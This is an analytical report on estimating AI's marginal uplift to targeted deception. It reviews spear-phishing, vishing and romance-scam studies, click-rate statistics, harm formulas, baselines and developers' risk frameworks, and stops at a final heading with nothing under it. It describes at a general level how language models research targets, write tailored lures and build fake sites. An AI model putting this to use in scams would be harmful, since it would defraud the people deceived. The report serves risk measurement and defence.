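# Measuring how much AI adds to the harm from targeted deception

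## Targeted deception and how attackers use AI for it

Targeted deception means deceiving a specific person with material tailored to them, to get access, money or information. Criminals did this long before AI could help. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the messages and do much of the preparation. Judging the risk requires estimating how much harm this adds to what the same criminals would have caused without AI.

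Two experiments on real recipients seem to give conflicting evidence about how well AI models write phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers. Of those who received an AI-written email, 54% clicked the link, the same share as among those who received one written by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on about 7,700 university employees. About 24% of recipients clicked on the human-written personalised emails, compared with about 10% for the AI-written ones.

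Even if the two had agreed, they would not have settled the question of harm. A click does not always lead to a loss, and a criminal whose emails succeed half as often can still do more damage by sending a hundred times as many.

### The main kinds of attack

Phishing is the use of messages that pretend to come from a legitimate source. In generic phishing, many recipients get the same message. For example, every employee of a university might get an email about resetting their password for the file-sharing service. The attacker expects nearly all of them to ignore it. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. For example, an invitation to join a research project might mention a biologist's latest paper. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) write that attackers traditionally had to choose between cheap, ineffective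 attacks and expensive, effective ones, because somebody had to research each spear-phishing target by hand. Much of the worry about AI is that it will make attacks both cheap and effective.

In executive impersonation, the attacker poses as a boss, for example by emailing an accounts clerk as the chief executive with instructions to wire money to a new supplier that day. The FBI counts such cases under "business email compromise", and its complaint centre, IC3, puts reported losses from that category at $3 billion for 2025. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), the bureau warned that chatbots can quickly produce official-sounding emails like these. Some of these emails contain only a payment instruction and no link, so a test that counts clicks would miss them.

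Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone. For example, a grandmother hears what sounds like her grandson, who says he has had an accident and needs money. By 2023 scammers were already cloning voices for such calls, as Hazell (2023) noted in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*.

Romance-baiting is much slower. A stranger sends a text that looks like a wrong number, apologises, keeps chatting, and over some weeks becomes a friend or romantic partner, then mentions a cryptocurrency platform. The platform is fake. It displays invented profits to encourage larger deposits, and victims who try to withdraw their money face fees and "system errors". They often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into hook (first contact), line (trust) and sinker (the money). Many people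 call the scam "pig butchering", a name these researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims.

### From choosing a target to cashing out

Researchers divide an attack into stages in different ways. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath count five phases, from collecting targets to validating and improving the emails. Their list and most of the experiments stop before anyone loses anything. A list that covers the harm has to continue further, with stages for choosing a target, researching them, making contact, winning their trust, getting them to take the requested action, and cashing out.

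Language models can now research targets and contact them without human help, and in tests they have also won people's trust on their own. There is less evidence that they can choose targets alone, and no experimental evidence that they can cash out alone.

**Choosing a target.** Romance-baiting crews look for people with money who also seem lonely or trusting, and they drop anyone who replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. An email campaign may need only a list of addresses. Czybik and colleagues scraped addresses from staff directories and departmental websites, then guessed more from common names. Ordinary software can do this without a language model. Picking the one clerk who can approve a payment is harder, and neither of the two experiments tested it, since one used volunteers and the other used a university's workforce.

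**Research.** Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool to research each participant. It started from the person's affiliation and field of work, searched the web, usually read two to five sources and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Czybik and colleagues gave their system only an email address. A search could tie public information to that address for 4,010 of 7,741 employees, and the system could do nothing with the others, almost half the workforce. Social media can fill some of this gap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used the Instagram posts of 200 users and found that ten posts per person were enough for both commercial and open-source models to write highly personal emails.

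The **contact** stage covers writing the lure (the message and its cover story), choosing a believable sender and delivering the result. Both email systems wrote their messages without a human author. In the larger trial, the model also chose the sender from a set of invented identities, though the researchers read every email before it went out and removed four. Some attacks also need an imitation website. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, found that some AI coding agents could build one, though how closely the sites resembled the originals varied widely and many of the models tested produced nothing usable. Phone calls can be automated too. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI caller on consenting participants, who played the part of a secretary and held only fictitious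 data.

**Winning trust.** A phishing attacker has to win the target's trust in the few seconds it takes to read an email, while romance-baiting takes weeks. Gressel and colleagues report that an AI agent earned more trust than human partners over seven days of texting with volunteers. The same team also interviewed insiders from real scam operations. All 34 people they asked from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies, with a human worker copying and pasting. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage.

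The **requested action** is what the attacker wants the victim to do, such as clicking a link, typing a password, installing an app or transferring money. A model can make the request, but the outcome depends on the victim and on any defences that still apply after the victim acts. Experimenters substitute something harmless. The link in the 101-person trial led to a survey, and the one in the 7,700-person trial led to a page of security advice.

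**Cashing out.** Attackers still have to use a stolen password to reach something valuable, and move stolen money through accounts where its owner cannot recover it. In the scam compounds, junior workers hand the victim over to senior specialists at this stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this work was too critical to automate. It requires people who can improvise when the victim resists, run the fake platform and launder the proceeds.

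### Click rates and how far to trust them

The usual measure of success is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test message. It can be calculated from messages sent or from messages delivered. In the larger trial, 330 people clicked on an AI-written personalised email, which is 10.0% of the 3,310 emails sent and 10.4% of the 3,177 delivered. A fifth of the AI-written generic emails never arrived, so their 65 clicks come to 3.0% of messages sent but 3.7% of messages delivered. The rate per message sent matters to an attacker who pays for each message, while the rate per message delivered is a better measure of how persuasive the text was.

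A click rate means little without a comparison, and the best way to get one is to decide at random who receives which email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues used a spreadsheet's random function to divide their volunteers into four groups. Random assignment tends to spread cautious, busy and gullible people evenly across groups, so if one group clicks far more often, the email is the likely cause.

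Comparisons between experiments lack this protection. The 101 volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, while the university's employees had received a notice that a phishing exercise was coming, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. The difference between 54% and 10% therefore doesn't show that AI phishing became less effective between 2024 and 2026.

Randomisation still leaves luck, and the 95% confidence interval puts a size on it. This is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a click rate p among n people, a simple version is

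p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the larger trial, counting delivered messages, 24 of the 99 people who received a human-written personalised email clicked. That is 24.2%, plus or minus 8.4 points, or about 16% to 33%. Of the 3,177 people who received an AI-written email, 330 clicked, which is 10.4%, plus or minus 1.1 points, or roughly 9% to 11%. The two ranges are far from overlapping, so chance is a poor explanation for the higher click rate on human-written emails.

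The smaller experiment found a tie between the AI and the experts, but each group had only about 25 people. At that size, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points in either direction, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of about 28 points. The experts could therefore have been 14 points better than the AI, as they were in the larger trial, and the experiment could easily have missed it. It would have been less likely to miss a lead of 2.4 to 1, which is the larger trial's gap expressed as a ratio. The two results conflict, but less sharply than the headline figures suggest.

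The formula accounts only for chance variation, not for an unusually talented human author or unusually wary recipients.

### From phishing tweets to field trials

Automated spear phishing predates chatbots. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) presented SNAP_R, a program that sorted Twitter users by how vulnerable or valuable they looked. For each target, it picked a topic from their posts, generated a short message about it with a link, and posted the message at the hour when the target was usually active. Seymour and Tully tested it on 90 users and reported a success rate "between 30% and 66%". The range is wide because web crawlers also follow links. The lower figure counts only visits that came through Twitter's link service, and the upper figure adds visits from countries where crawlers were unlikely.

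*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) describes a two-hour contest between a program and a person using prepared messages. The program reached 819 targets and got at most 275 clicks (34%), while the person reached 129 and got at most 49 (38%). The person did slightly better per message, but the program got more than five times as many clicks because it was faster. One person is a small sample, but the result shows how click rate alone can understate the harm from an attacker who is slightly less persuasive and much faster.

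SNAP_R's broken English did not stand out on Twitter, where it was common. Convincing emails were harder to generate until models could write fluently. Hazell, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had GPT-4 write a script that collected the Wikipedia page of every British member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned each page into a short biography, and the models used these to write personalised emails for more than 600 members, mentioning their constituencies, parties and interests. An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the key steps. The exercise is good evidence of the cost and the skill an attacker needs, but it doesn't measure how many people would have been deceived, because he never sent the emails to the politicians.

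Trials on people began the same year. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 alone had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that humans wrote using a manual on deceptive messages. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation, sent to roughly 9,000 university employees. The AI-written emails did about as well, but all the emails came from a handful of templates and were not tailored to each person. The 101-person experiment followed in late 2024 and was published in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), with the same click rates. Czybik and colleagues then sent individually written emails to thousands of recipients.

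All these trials lag behind the technology. The 2024 experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 experiment used small open models that ran on a single graphics card, to represent an attacker who avoids commercial services for fear of detection. The best models of late 2026 could achieve higher click rates than either experiment found.

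## Defining the added harm to be estimated

Marginal uplift is the expected harm when attackers have the AI system minus the expected harm when they use their best alternative. Each of these two amounts, counted over a year, is a product of four numbers:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" here means the statistical average. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, would average two successes a year, though there may be none one year and five the next. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors for cyberattacks.

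A success here is an attempt that ends in a loss for the victim, so the chance of success is lower than the click rate. "Attempt" also needs a fixed meaning. If a scammer sends a clerk one email and two reminders, that could count as one attempt or three, and the chance of success per attempt is about three times as high if it counts as one. Counting each person approached as one attempt, rather than each message, also works for romance-baiting, where a scammer may send one person hundreds of texts.

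Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong estimate when attackers differ. Suppose one attacker makes 1,000 attempts with a 0.1% chance of success each, and another makes 10 attempts with a 10% chance each. Each would claim one victim on average, for a total of two. But the average attacker makes 505 attempts and the average success rate is 5.05%, so multiplying these averages for two attackers gives 51 victims. Calculating the harm separately for each kind of attacker and target, then adding the results, avoids this error.

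### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Efficacy uplift is a rise in the chance that one attempt succeeds. Volume uplift is a rise in the number of attempts, because each attacker makes more or because new people take up the crime. Target uplift is an increase in the range of people or organisations that criminals can attack or find worth attacking. For example, a translation tool might let a gang approach people whose language none of its members speak.

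These can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case:

| | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.4% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected victims | 200 | 800 |
| Expected yearly harm | $1 million | $4 million |

Harm quadrupled even though the success rate fell to 0.4 times its earlier level, because volume rose by a factor of 10 (10 × 0.4 = 4). If nothing else changes, harm rises whenever the product of these two factors is greater than 1.

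Factors like these are easier to interpret than dollar amounts. The lower success rate alone would have cut harm by $600,000, and the extra volume alone would have added $9 million. These amounts don't sum to the actual rise of $3 million, because the dollar effect of each change depends on the size of the other.

In Seymour and Tully's Twitter contest, the program's speed outweighed its slightly lower click rate. Going by the trial on university employees, an attacker using the AI would need to send about 2.4 times as many emails to match the clicks from human-written personalised ones. At the few cents or less that Hazell paid per email, this would not be hard unless the extra volume triggered spam filters.

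Target uplift adds a new group of targets to the sum. Suppose the attackers in the table also start approaching small firms they used to ignore, making 50,000 attempts with a 0.2% chance of success and a loss of $1,000 per success. That adds 100 victims and $100,000 of harm. The average loss per victim falls from $5,000 to about $4,560 even though total harm rises, so the average alone would wrongly suggest an improvement.

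AI might also increase how much attackers take from the same kind of victim, perhaps by keeping a romance scam going longer. None of the three terms covers this increase, so an estimate should list it separately.

### Victim harm and attacker profit

The loss in the formula is the victim's loss, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gain. If a victim wires $10,000 and the people who launder it keep $4,000, the attacker receives $6,000 and still has to pay for the campaign. A thief might sell an employee's stolen password for $500, while the employer spends $50,000 investigating and repairing the damage. If the bank reverses a transfer in time, the attacker gets nothing, and the victim may lose only a few hours and some sleep. If a bank refunds its customer, the loss shifts to the bank and should be counted only once.

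A tool that cuts the price of a phishing campaign by 95% raises the criminal's profit, but it does no extra harm if the criminal sends the same emails to the same people. It adds harm if the saving leads to more attempts, draws in new criminals or makes more people profitable to attack. An estimate of added harm can therefore use profit to predict how attackers will behave, but not as a measure of the harm itself. Some attackers don't want money. A spy who tricks an official into handing over documents has no revenue to count, and an estimate in dollars will miss most of the damage.

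### What attackers would do without the system

The subtraction requires a counterfactual, which is what the same attackers would do without the AI system. Many would use a cruder method than having a skilled person write each email by hand.

Suppose a fraudster with a week to spend could send either 50 careful handwritten emails, each with a 4% chance of success, or 10,000 copies of a template, each with a 0.05% chance. The handwritten emails would bring two victims on average and the template five. If victims lose similar amounts and both campaigns cost about the same, the template is the better option, even though each copy is 80 times less likely to work. Now suppose an AI system lets the fraudster send 5,000 tailored emails with a 0.3% chance each, for an average of 15 victims. The marginal uplift is ten victims, because the fraudster would otherwise have used the template. The success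 rate per email with AI is six times the template's but less than a tenth of the handwritten emails'. A test that compares AI only with expert writers therefore gives the right uplift only for attackers who would otherwise have used expert writers.

The other choice is how much AI to remove in the comparison. Removing one model leaves attackers with all the others, while removing all AI leaves them with templates, writing by hand and ordinary software. The right comparison depends on the decision the estimate will inform.

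For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the relevant alternative is the AI that attackers can already get, including open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. If a free model already writes equally good lures, withholding a new one prevents little fraud. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses such comparisons to set the level of testing, with the heaviest for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models and light testing for those well behind. But it notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. A comparison on release day is also not enough, because users can retrain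 a downloaded model and weaken its safeguards.

A threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer has promised to act, needs a fixed baseline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2025 biology threshold, which is based on how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021. Fewer thresholds cover fraud than biology. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had decided to handle manipulation risks through its terms of service, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulatory obligations, includes harmful manipulation.

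A fixed year is only a rough stand-in for a world without AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Subtracting the fraud losses of 2021 from those of 2025 would attribute to AI any growth that came from other causes, such as more people owning cryptocurrency. The right comparison is with 2025 as it would have been without AI, which has to be estimated because it can't be observed.

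Banks, employers and email providers can't control which AI models exist, so to plan defences they need to compare the attacks people will make using AI with those the same attackers would realistically make without it, which often means sending a template. They also need to know which factor changed. If attackers send more messages, defenders need better filtering. If the messages are more persuasive, defenders need checks that still work after an employee believes the email, such as a phone call to confirm a new bank account. If attackers choose new targets, defenders need to warn people who didn't previously receive such messages.

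Developers have not settled on a shared baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies can therefore both report a small "marginal risk" while measuring it against different baselines.

### A six-step framework and the dispute over Hazell

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, here the risk that open-weight models add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. They adapted the steps from threat modelling in computer security and tried them on seven published studies of misuse, including Hazell's.

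1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how attackers would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have. Hazell did this clearly, describing low-skilled criminals who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning the harm that occurs without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful phishing, but no wider analysis of how much damage it does.
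3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, and how well they work. Kapoor and colleagues found little on this in Hazell's paper and marked the step as absent.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds nothing here, and neither does an email that a filter would stop whoever wrote it. They marked this step absent too, because Hazell had not analysed whether open models could help attackers get past existing protections.
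5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with AI of their own. Hazell discussed AI-based defences and the governance of models, but not whether existing defences would be enough.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues thought Hazell should have examined, for example, whether writing the emails was already cheap without AI.

Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete. They considered these studies insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk, but stressed that this did not make them wrong. Following the steps, they found low marginal risk from using open models to search for software flaws. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce them.

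In terms of the formula, steps 2 and 3 concern the harm without the new system, and step 4 concerns the change. The framework doesn't require numbers, so a study could complete every step without establishing whether the added harm was a million dollars or a billion. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the framework offers no way to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits.

In an online discussion, a reader objected to the verdict on Hazell, asking how a study showing that language models could greatly scale up spear phishing could count as no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor replied that creating content is only part of an attack, and that Hazell had not shown that the emails could get past spam filters and other defences, or that open models were riskier than closed ones.

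The reader accepted that the study left those gaps, but expected AI-written emails to get through at least as well as human-written ones and thought closed models would be easier to police. A co-author doubted the last point, because the text of a phishing email can be entirely innocent when the harm is in a link or attachment that the model doesn't handle. The co-author added that a model that refused to write any persuasive personalised email would also refuse marketers. The reader replied that a company running a closed service can see much more than one email, including the account behind it, the account's other requests and how they compare with other users' requests.

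The argument over open and closed models matters for release policy, but AI could add a great deal to phishing even if both kinds were equally dangerous. Hazell's study is evidence about one factor in that added harm, the volume of phishing, because the low cost and modest skill required suggest more attempts per attacker and perhaps more attackers. The study had no data on the chance of success, and since the factors multiply, the extra attempts add no harm if filters stop every email and a great deal if they stop half. Kapoor and colleagues were therefore right that the study could not establish added harm, though the critics were right that it was still evidence about volume.

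Czybik and colleagues have since provided some of the missing evidence. In their trial, 96% of the AI-written personalised emails arrived. Filters would probably block more emails from a criminal campaign, because the trial's links were harmless and so could not trigger filters that look for known malicious sites.

### When the baseline rises with each release

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in harm. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds less than 10% to the harm from existing models, and ten models in a row each add 8%. All ten comply with the rule, but harm rises to 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.2 times its original level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, whose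 members are AI developers, calls this "risk creep".

The subtraction itself is sound. If H₀ is the harm before any of the models and Hₙ the harm after the nth, then with everything else held constant,

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀

The differences that individual models make add up to the full increase in harm. That total is missed only if each developer reports its own difference and nobody tracks the sum, so an estimate should give both. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes periodic reports meant to be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

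A harder problem arises when companies use rivals' models as a reason to relax their own safeguards, because the least careful company could then set the standard for everyone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. These policies change often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

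Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing safeguards to match an equally capable rival leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The first two conditions may not hold for fraud. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT, the best-known product, and such workers may never set up an open-weight model. If so, weakening ChatGPT's safeguards would add harm even if an equally capable model without safeguards were free to download.

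Some critics reject the comparison on moral grounds. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people, and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. This objection is to treating a small uplift as permission. It gives no reason to doubt the measurement, and someone who accepts it can still use the estimate to decide where defences are most urgent.

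### Displaced crime

Criminals who start using AI usually stop doing something else. Suppose police trace $4 million of losses to AI-written emails, and the same gangs have abandoned template campaigns that would have taken $2.5 million. The marginal uplift is the difference, $1.5 million. Counting every loss that involved AI would give $4 million, more than twice the marginal uplift.

The insiders' accounts show how large this error could be. The insiders used ChatGPT mostly as a writing aid, in a business that already employed people to talk to victims. Nearly all of a compound's takings might now count as "AI-assisted", but the compound would have stolen much of that money without AI. The uplift comes from what the tool changed, such as how many victims one worker can handle at a time or which languages the compound can work in.

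Displacement happens among victims too. If two gangs target the same pensioner's savings and the one with AI steals them first, the pensioner loses no more than before. An estimate that adds up each gang's gains would wrongly record an increase in harm. To avoid this, both sides of the subtraction have to include all deception aimed at the same population, whether or not it uses AI. Total AI-assisted losses are then normally an upper limit on the uplift. The exception is when AI also makes the old methods work better, for instance by generating so many suspicious emails that a company's security staff stop checking the reports.

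## Choosing the human attackers to compare with

To measure efficacy uplift, an experiment has to compare the AI's success rate with that of human attackers. The human rate depends heavily on which people the experimenters choose and what task they set. In the 101-person experiment by Heiding and colleagues, recipients clicked on the AI's emails about 4.5 times as often as on an adapted spam email, but no more often than on an email by human experts. The AI therefore seems to add a lot when the baseline is adapted spam, but little or nothing when it is the work of skilled people.

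### From reused spam to working criminals

Experimenters have six main options. The first five run roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

1. Reused spam costs an attacker almost nothing. If AI beats it, AI can improve on ordinary mass phishing, but skilled attackers might still do better than the AI.
2. Novices have little practice at deception. If AI beats them, an unskilled person could probably do better by letting it write the message. A direct test would have novices work with and without the AI, since some might spoil its drafts or ignore them.
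3. One expert email shared by a group shows how far a skilled writer can get with a single message. The comparison shows whether writing to each person separately is worth the trouble for that group.
4. An expert who writes to each target, with a fixed number of minutes for each, does the same job as the AI. Claims that AI can replace skilled labour in spear phishing need this baseline.
5. A professional red team consists of specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. If AI matches them, it can do the work of paid professionals, though many criminals put in far less effort.
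6. Working criminals are the people whose behaviour an estimate of harm is about. Researchers can't commission fraud from them, so they have to study messages criminals have already sent or interview insiders, as Gressel and colleagues did with scam-compound workers.

Reused spam is the weakest of these baselines, but it is the only one of the first five that real criminals probably wrote.

Beating a strong baseline is more informative than losing to it, because AI emails that beat a red team's would very probably beat a novice's too, while emails that lose may still be much better than what most attackers would otherwise send. The right baseline also depends on what the attacker would do without AI. Reused spam is close to right for a fraudster who would otherwise send a template. For a gang that already researches accounts clerks by hand, reused spam would exaggerate the uplift, and an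 expert who writes to each target is a better comparison.

### One email for everyone

Heiding and colleagues recruited their volunteers with flyers and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Group | What each person received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The same adapted spam email | 3 of 26 (12%) |
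| Human experts | The same expert-written email | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI | An email written for that person | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human edits | An email written for that person, which a human checked | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The "experts" were the researchers themselves. They wrote one email inviting recipients to join an interdisciplinary research project, a topic that would suit a student in almost any field. They call the email semi-personalised because it relied only on knowing that the recipients studied or worked at a university. The AI had a profile of each person and could mention their own projects. The two groups differed in who wrote the email, how much the writer knew about the recipients, and whether each recipient got a separate message. The experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

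Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the shared email worked for this sample but would probably do badly with a larger, more varied audience. The AI might do better than the shared email in such a group. But experts who had the same profiles and wrote to each person individually might also have done better than 54%.

A mistake in the expert emails makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Heiding and colleagues report in the journal version that in 11 of the 24 emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with only five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as the experts intended. The sample is too small to tell whether the mistake increased clicks.

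Both versions of the paper describe the AI as "on par" with the human attackers. Even if we accept the 54%, the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 28 points, so equal performance is only one of many possibilities. The researchers planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a "large" effect, which is a gap of roughly 35 points for two groups of about 25 when one group clicks 54% of the time. That sample was large enough to show that the AI beat the adapted spam, by 42 points, plus or minus 23.

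Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes many more people. For click rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of n people is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/n)

To show that the AI's rate is within five points of the experts' rate, an experiment would need about 770 people in each group, even if the two observed rates were identical.

The control email was also better than ordinary spam. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned down its wording until email programs accepted it. They dropped the messages that filters blocked, because they wanted to test people, not the filters. They had expected fewer than 5% of people to click on the control email. A criminal who reused raw spam would probably get fewer than 12% of people to click, so the AI's advantage over raw spam could be larger than the experiment found.

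An attacker without AI who wanted to deceive these volunteers could have sent them all the shared expert email. Compared with that email, the best estimate of the AI's efficacy uplift is zero, with the same wide margin of error. The AI could provide uplift over a skilled writer only by targeting groups that no single email suits, or by saving labour.

IBM's 2023 test had far more recipients but the same weakness. According to SecurityWeek, the company's red team wrote one email, ChatGPT wrote another, and each went to 800 employees of a healthcare firm. ABA Banking Journal (2023) gives click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's, and says employees reported ChatGPT's as phishing more often. The 3-point gap is just within its margin of error of about 3.2 points, so it could be due to chance.

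If IBM had sent each email to 80,000 people, that margin would have almost disappeared, but IBM still would not have known whether the red team's next email would beat ChatGPT's next one. Comparing ChatGPT with red teams in general requires many messages, preferably from several writers. The choice of firm also limits the result. TechRepublic reported that two other organisations withdrew because their security chiefs feared the emails would fool too many employees, so the firm that stayed may have been unusually confident in its staff.

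### The 54% figure in industry reports

In its Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated phishing emails had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". It gave no sample size and didn't mention expert-written emails. Both percentages match the click rates of Heiding and colleagues' AI and control groups. Microsoft's next claim, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, also matches one in their paper.

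Others then changed the description of the 12%. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* goes on to compare them with "human ones", although the article quotes Microsoft's wording. Tech Newsday's *CrowdStrike's 2025 Global Threat Outlook*, a summary of a security company's report, gives the 12% as the rate for "human-written lures". That may be literally true, since people probably wrote the original spam, but readers will think AI writes phishing emails 4.5 times better than people do. In the same experiment, the experts' email also got 54%.

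The ratio is also fragile because it rests on 14 clicks in one group of 26 and three in another. One more click on the spam would have cut the AI's advantage to a factor of 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7. Microsoft's comparison is reasonable for an organisation worried about better mass phishing, but the organisation needs to know that the baseline was a single email with three clicks.

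### When the human score changes

Heiding and colleagues present their 2024 result as a large improvement on the previous year, when AI needed human help to match experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the 2023 study by some of the same researchers, all four groups received an email about a coffee-shop gift card, with essentially the same email going to everyone in a group. The human writers followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant that was devised by Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers. GPT-4 worked from a one-sentence request. The human email also had a logo and named the university, so presentation and local detail may explain some of its lead over GPT-4's email.

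Besides click rates of 30–44% for GPT-4 and 69–79% for the human email, the study reported 19–28% for reused phishing and 43–81% for GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad. The lower figure in each range counts everyone. The higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey, and who may not have been reading their email. Both figures count the same clicks, so leaving people out can only raise the rate. This removed nearly half of the combined group but about an eighth of the human-email group, so the combined method could have been much less effective than the human email or slightly more effective.

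Counting everyone, the AI's score rose from 30% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, while the human email's score fell from 69% to 54%. If the 2024 experts had matched the 2023 human score, the AI would have been 15 points behind instead of level. The human score may have fallen because a research project and a free coffee appeal to people differently, rather than because the humans became less skilled. The researchers' own ratings, which don't depend on the human score, also suggest that the AI improved. They judged that 71% of its emails needed no changes in 2024, up from 25% in 2023.

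A longer series comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training and sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives these click rates:

| Round | AI | Human red team | AI compared with humans, according to Hoxhunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
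| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reported this as a 55% improvement in AI performance. The 55 comes from adding 31 and 24. The AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the human rate had fallen by almost half. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) attributes that fall to people getting better at spotting human-written phishing, and notes that everyone in the data had been through Hoxhunt's training.

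Perhaps these employees had learned to recognise the house style of Hoxhunt's human writers. But in November 2024, the human emails did much better than the AI emails among people with more than six months of training, who should have known that style best.

Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 click rates directly with later ones, because the first round used single prompts to ChatGPT and the later rounds used an AI agent that the company kept refining. The change between the last two rounds is better evidence of progress. The AI's click rate rose by about a third, while the human rate barely changed.

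Even this part of the series is hard to check. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-made emails in each of the last two rounds but doesn't give the number of human-written ones. Chance could explain the gap in March 2025 if it sent 2,000 of those, but not if it sent 70,000. The company also doesn't define "elite" or say whether it assigned people to the two kinds of email at random. The size of the 2023 round is unclear too, since Hoxhunt (2023) put it at more than 53,000 users and the later report mentions a user base of over 2.5 million.

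Hoxhunt's results also don't separate AI work from human work. Its agent wrote new lures based on details such as a person's role and country, but it also improved attacks that humans had designed, and the company published a single click rate for both. Some of the AI's success may therefore be due to the human attackers it was being compared with. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent. The series is reasonable evidence that AI emails had become competitive with those of one company's red team by early 2025, but weak evidence about the size of any lead.

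### Conditions to match or report

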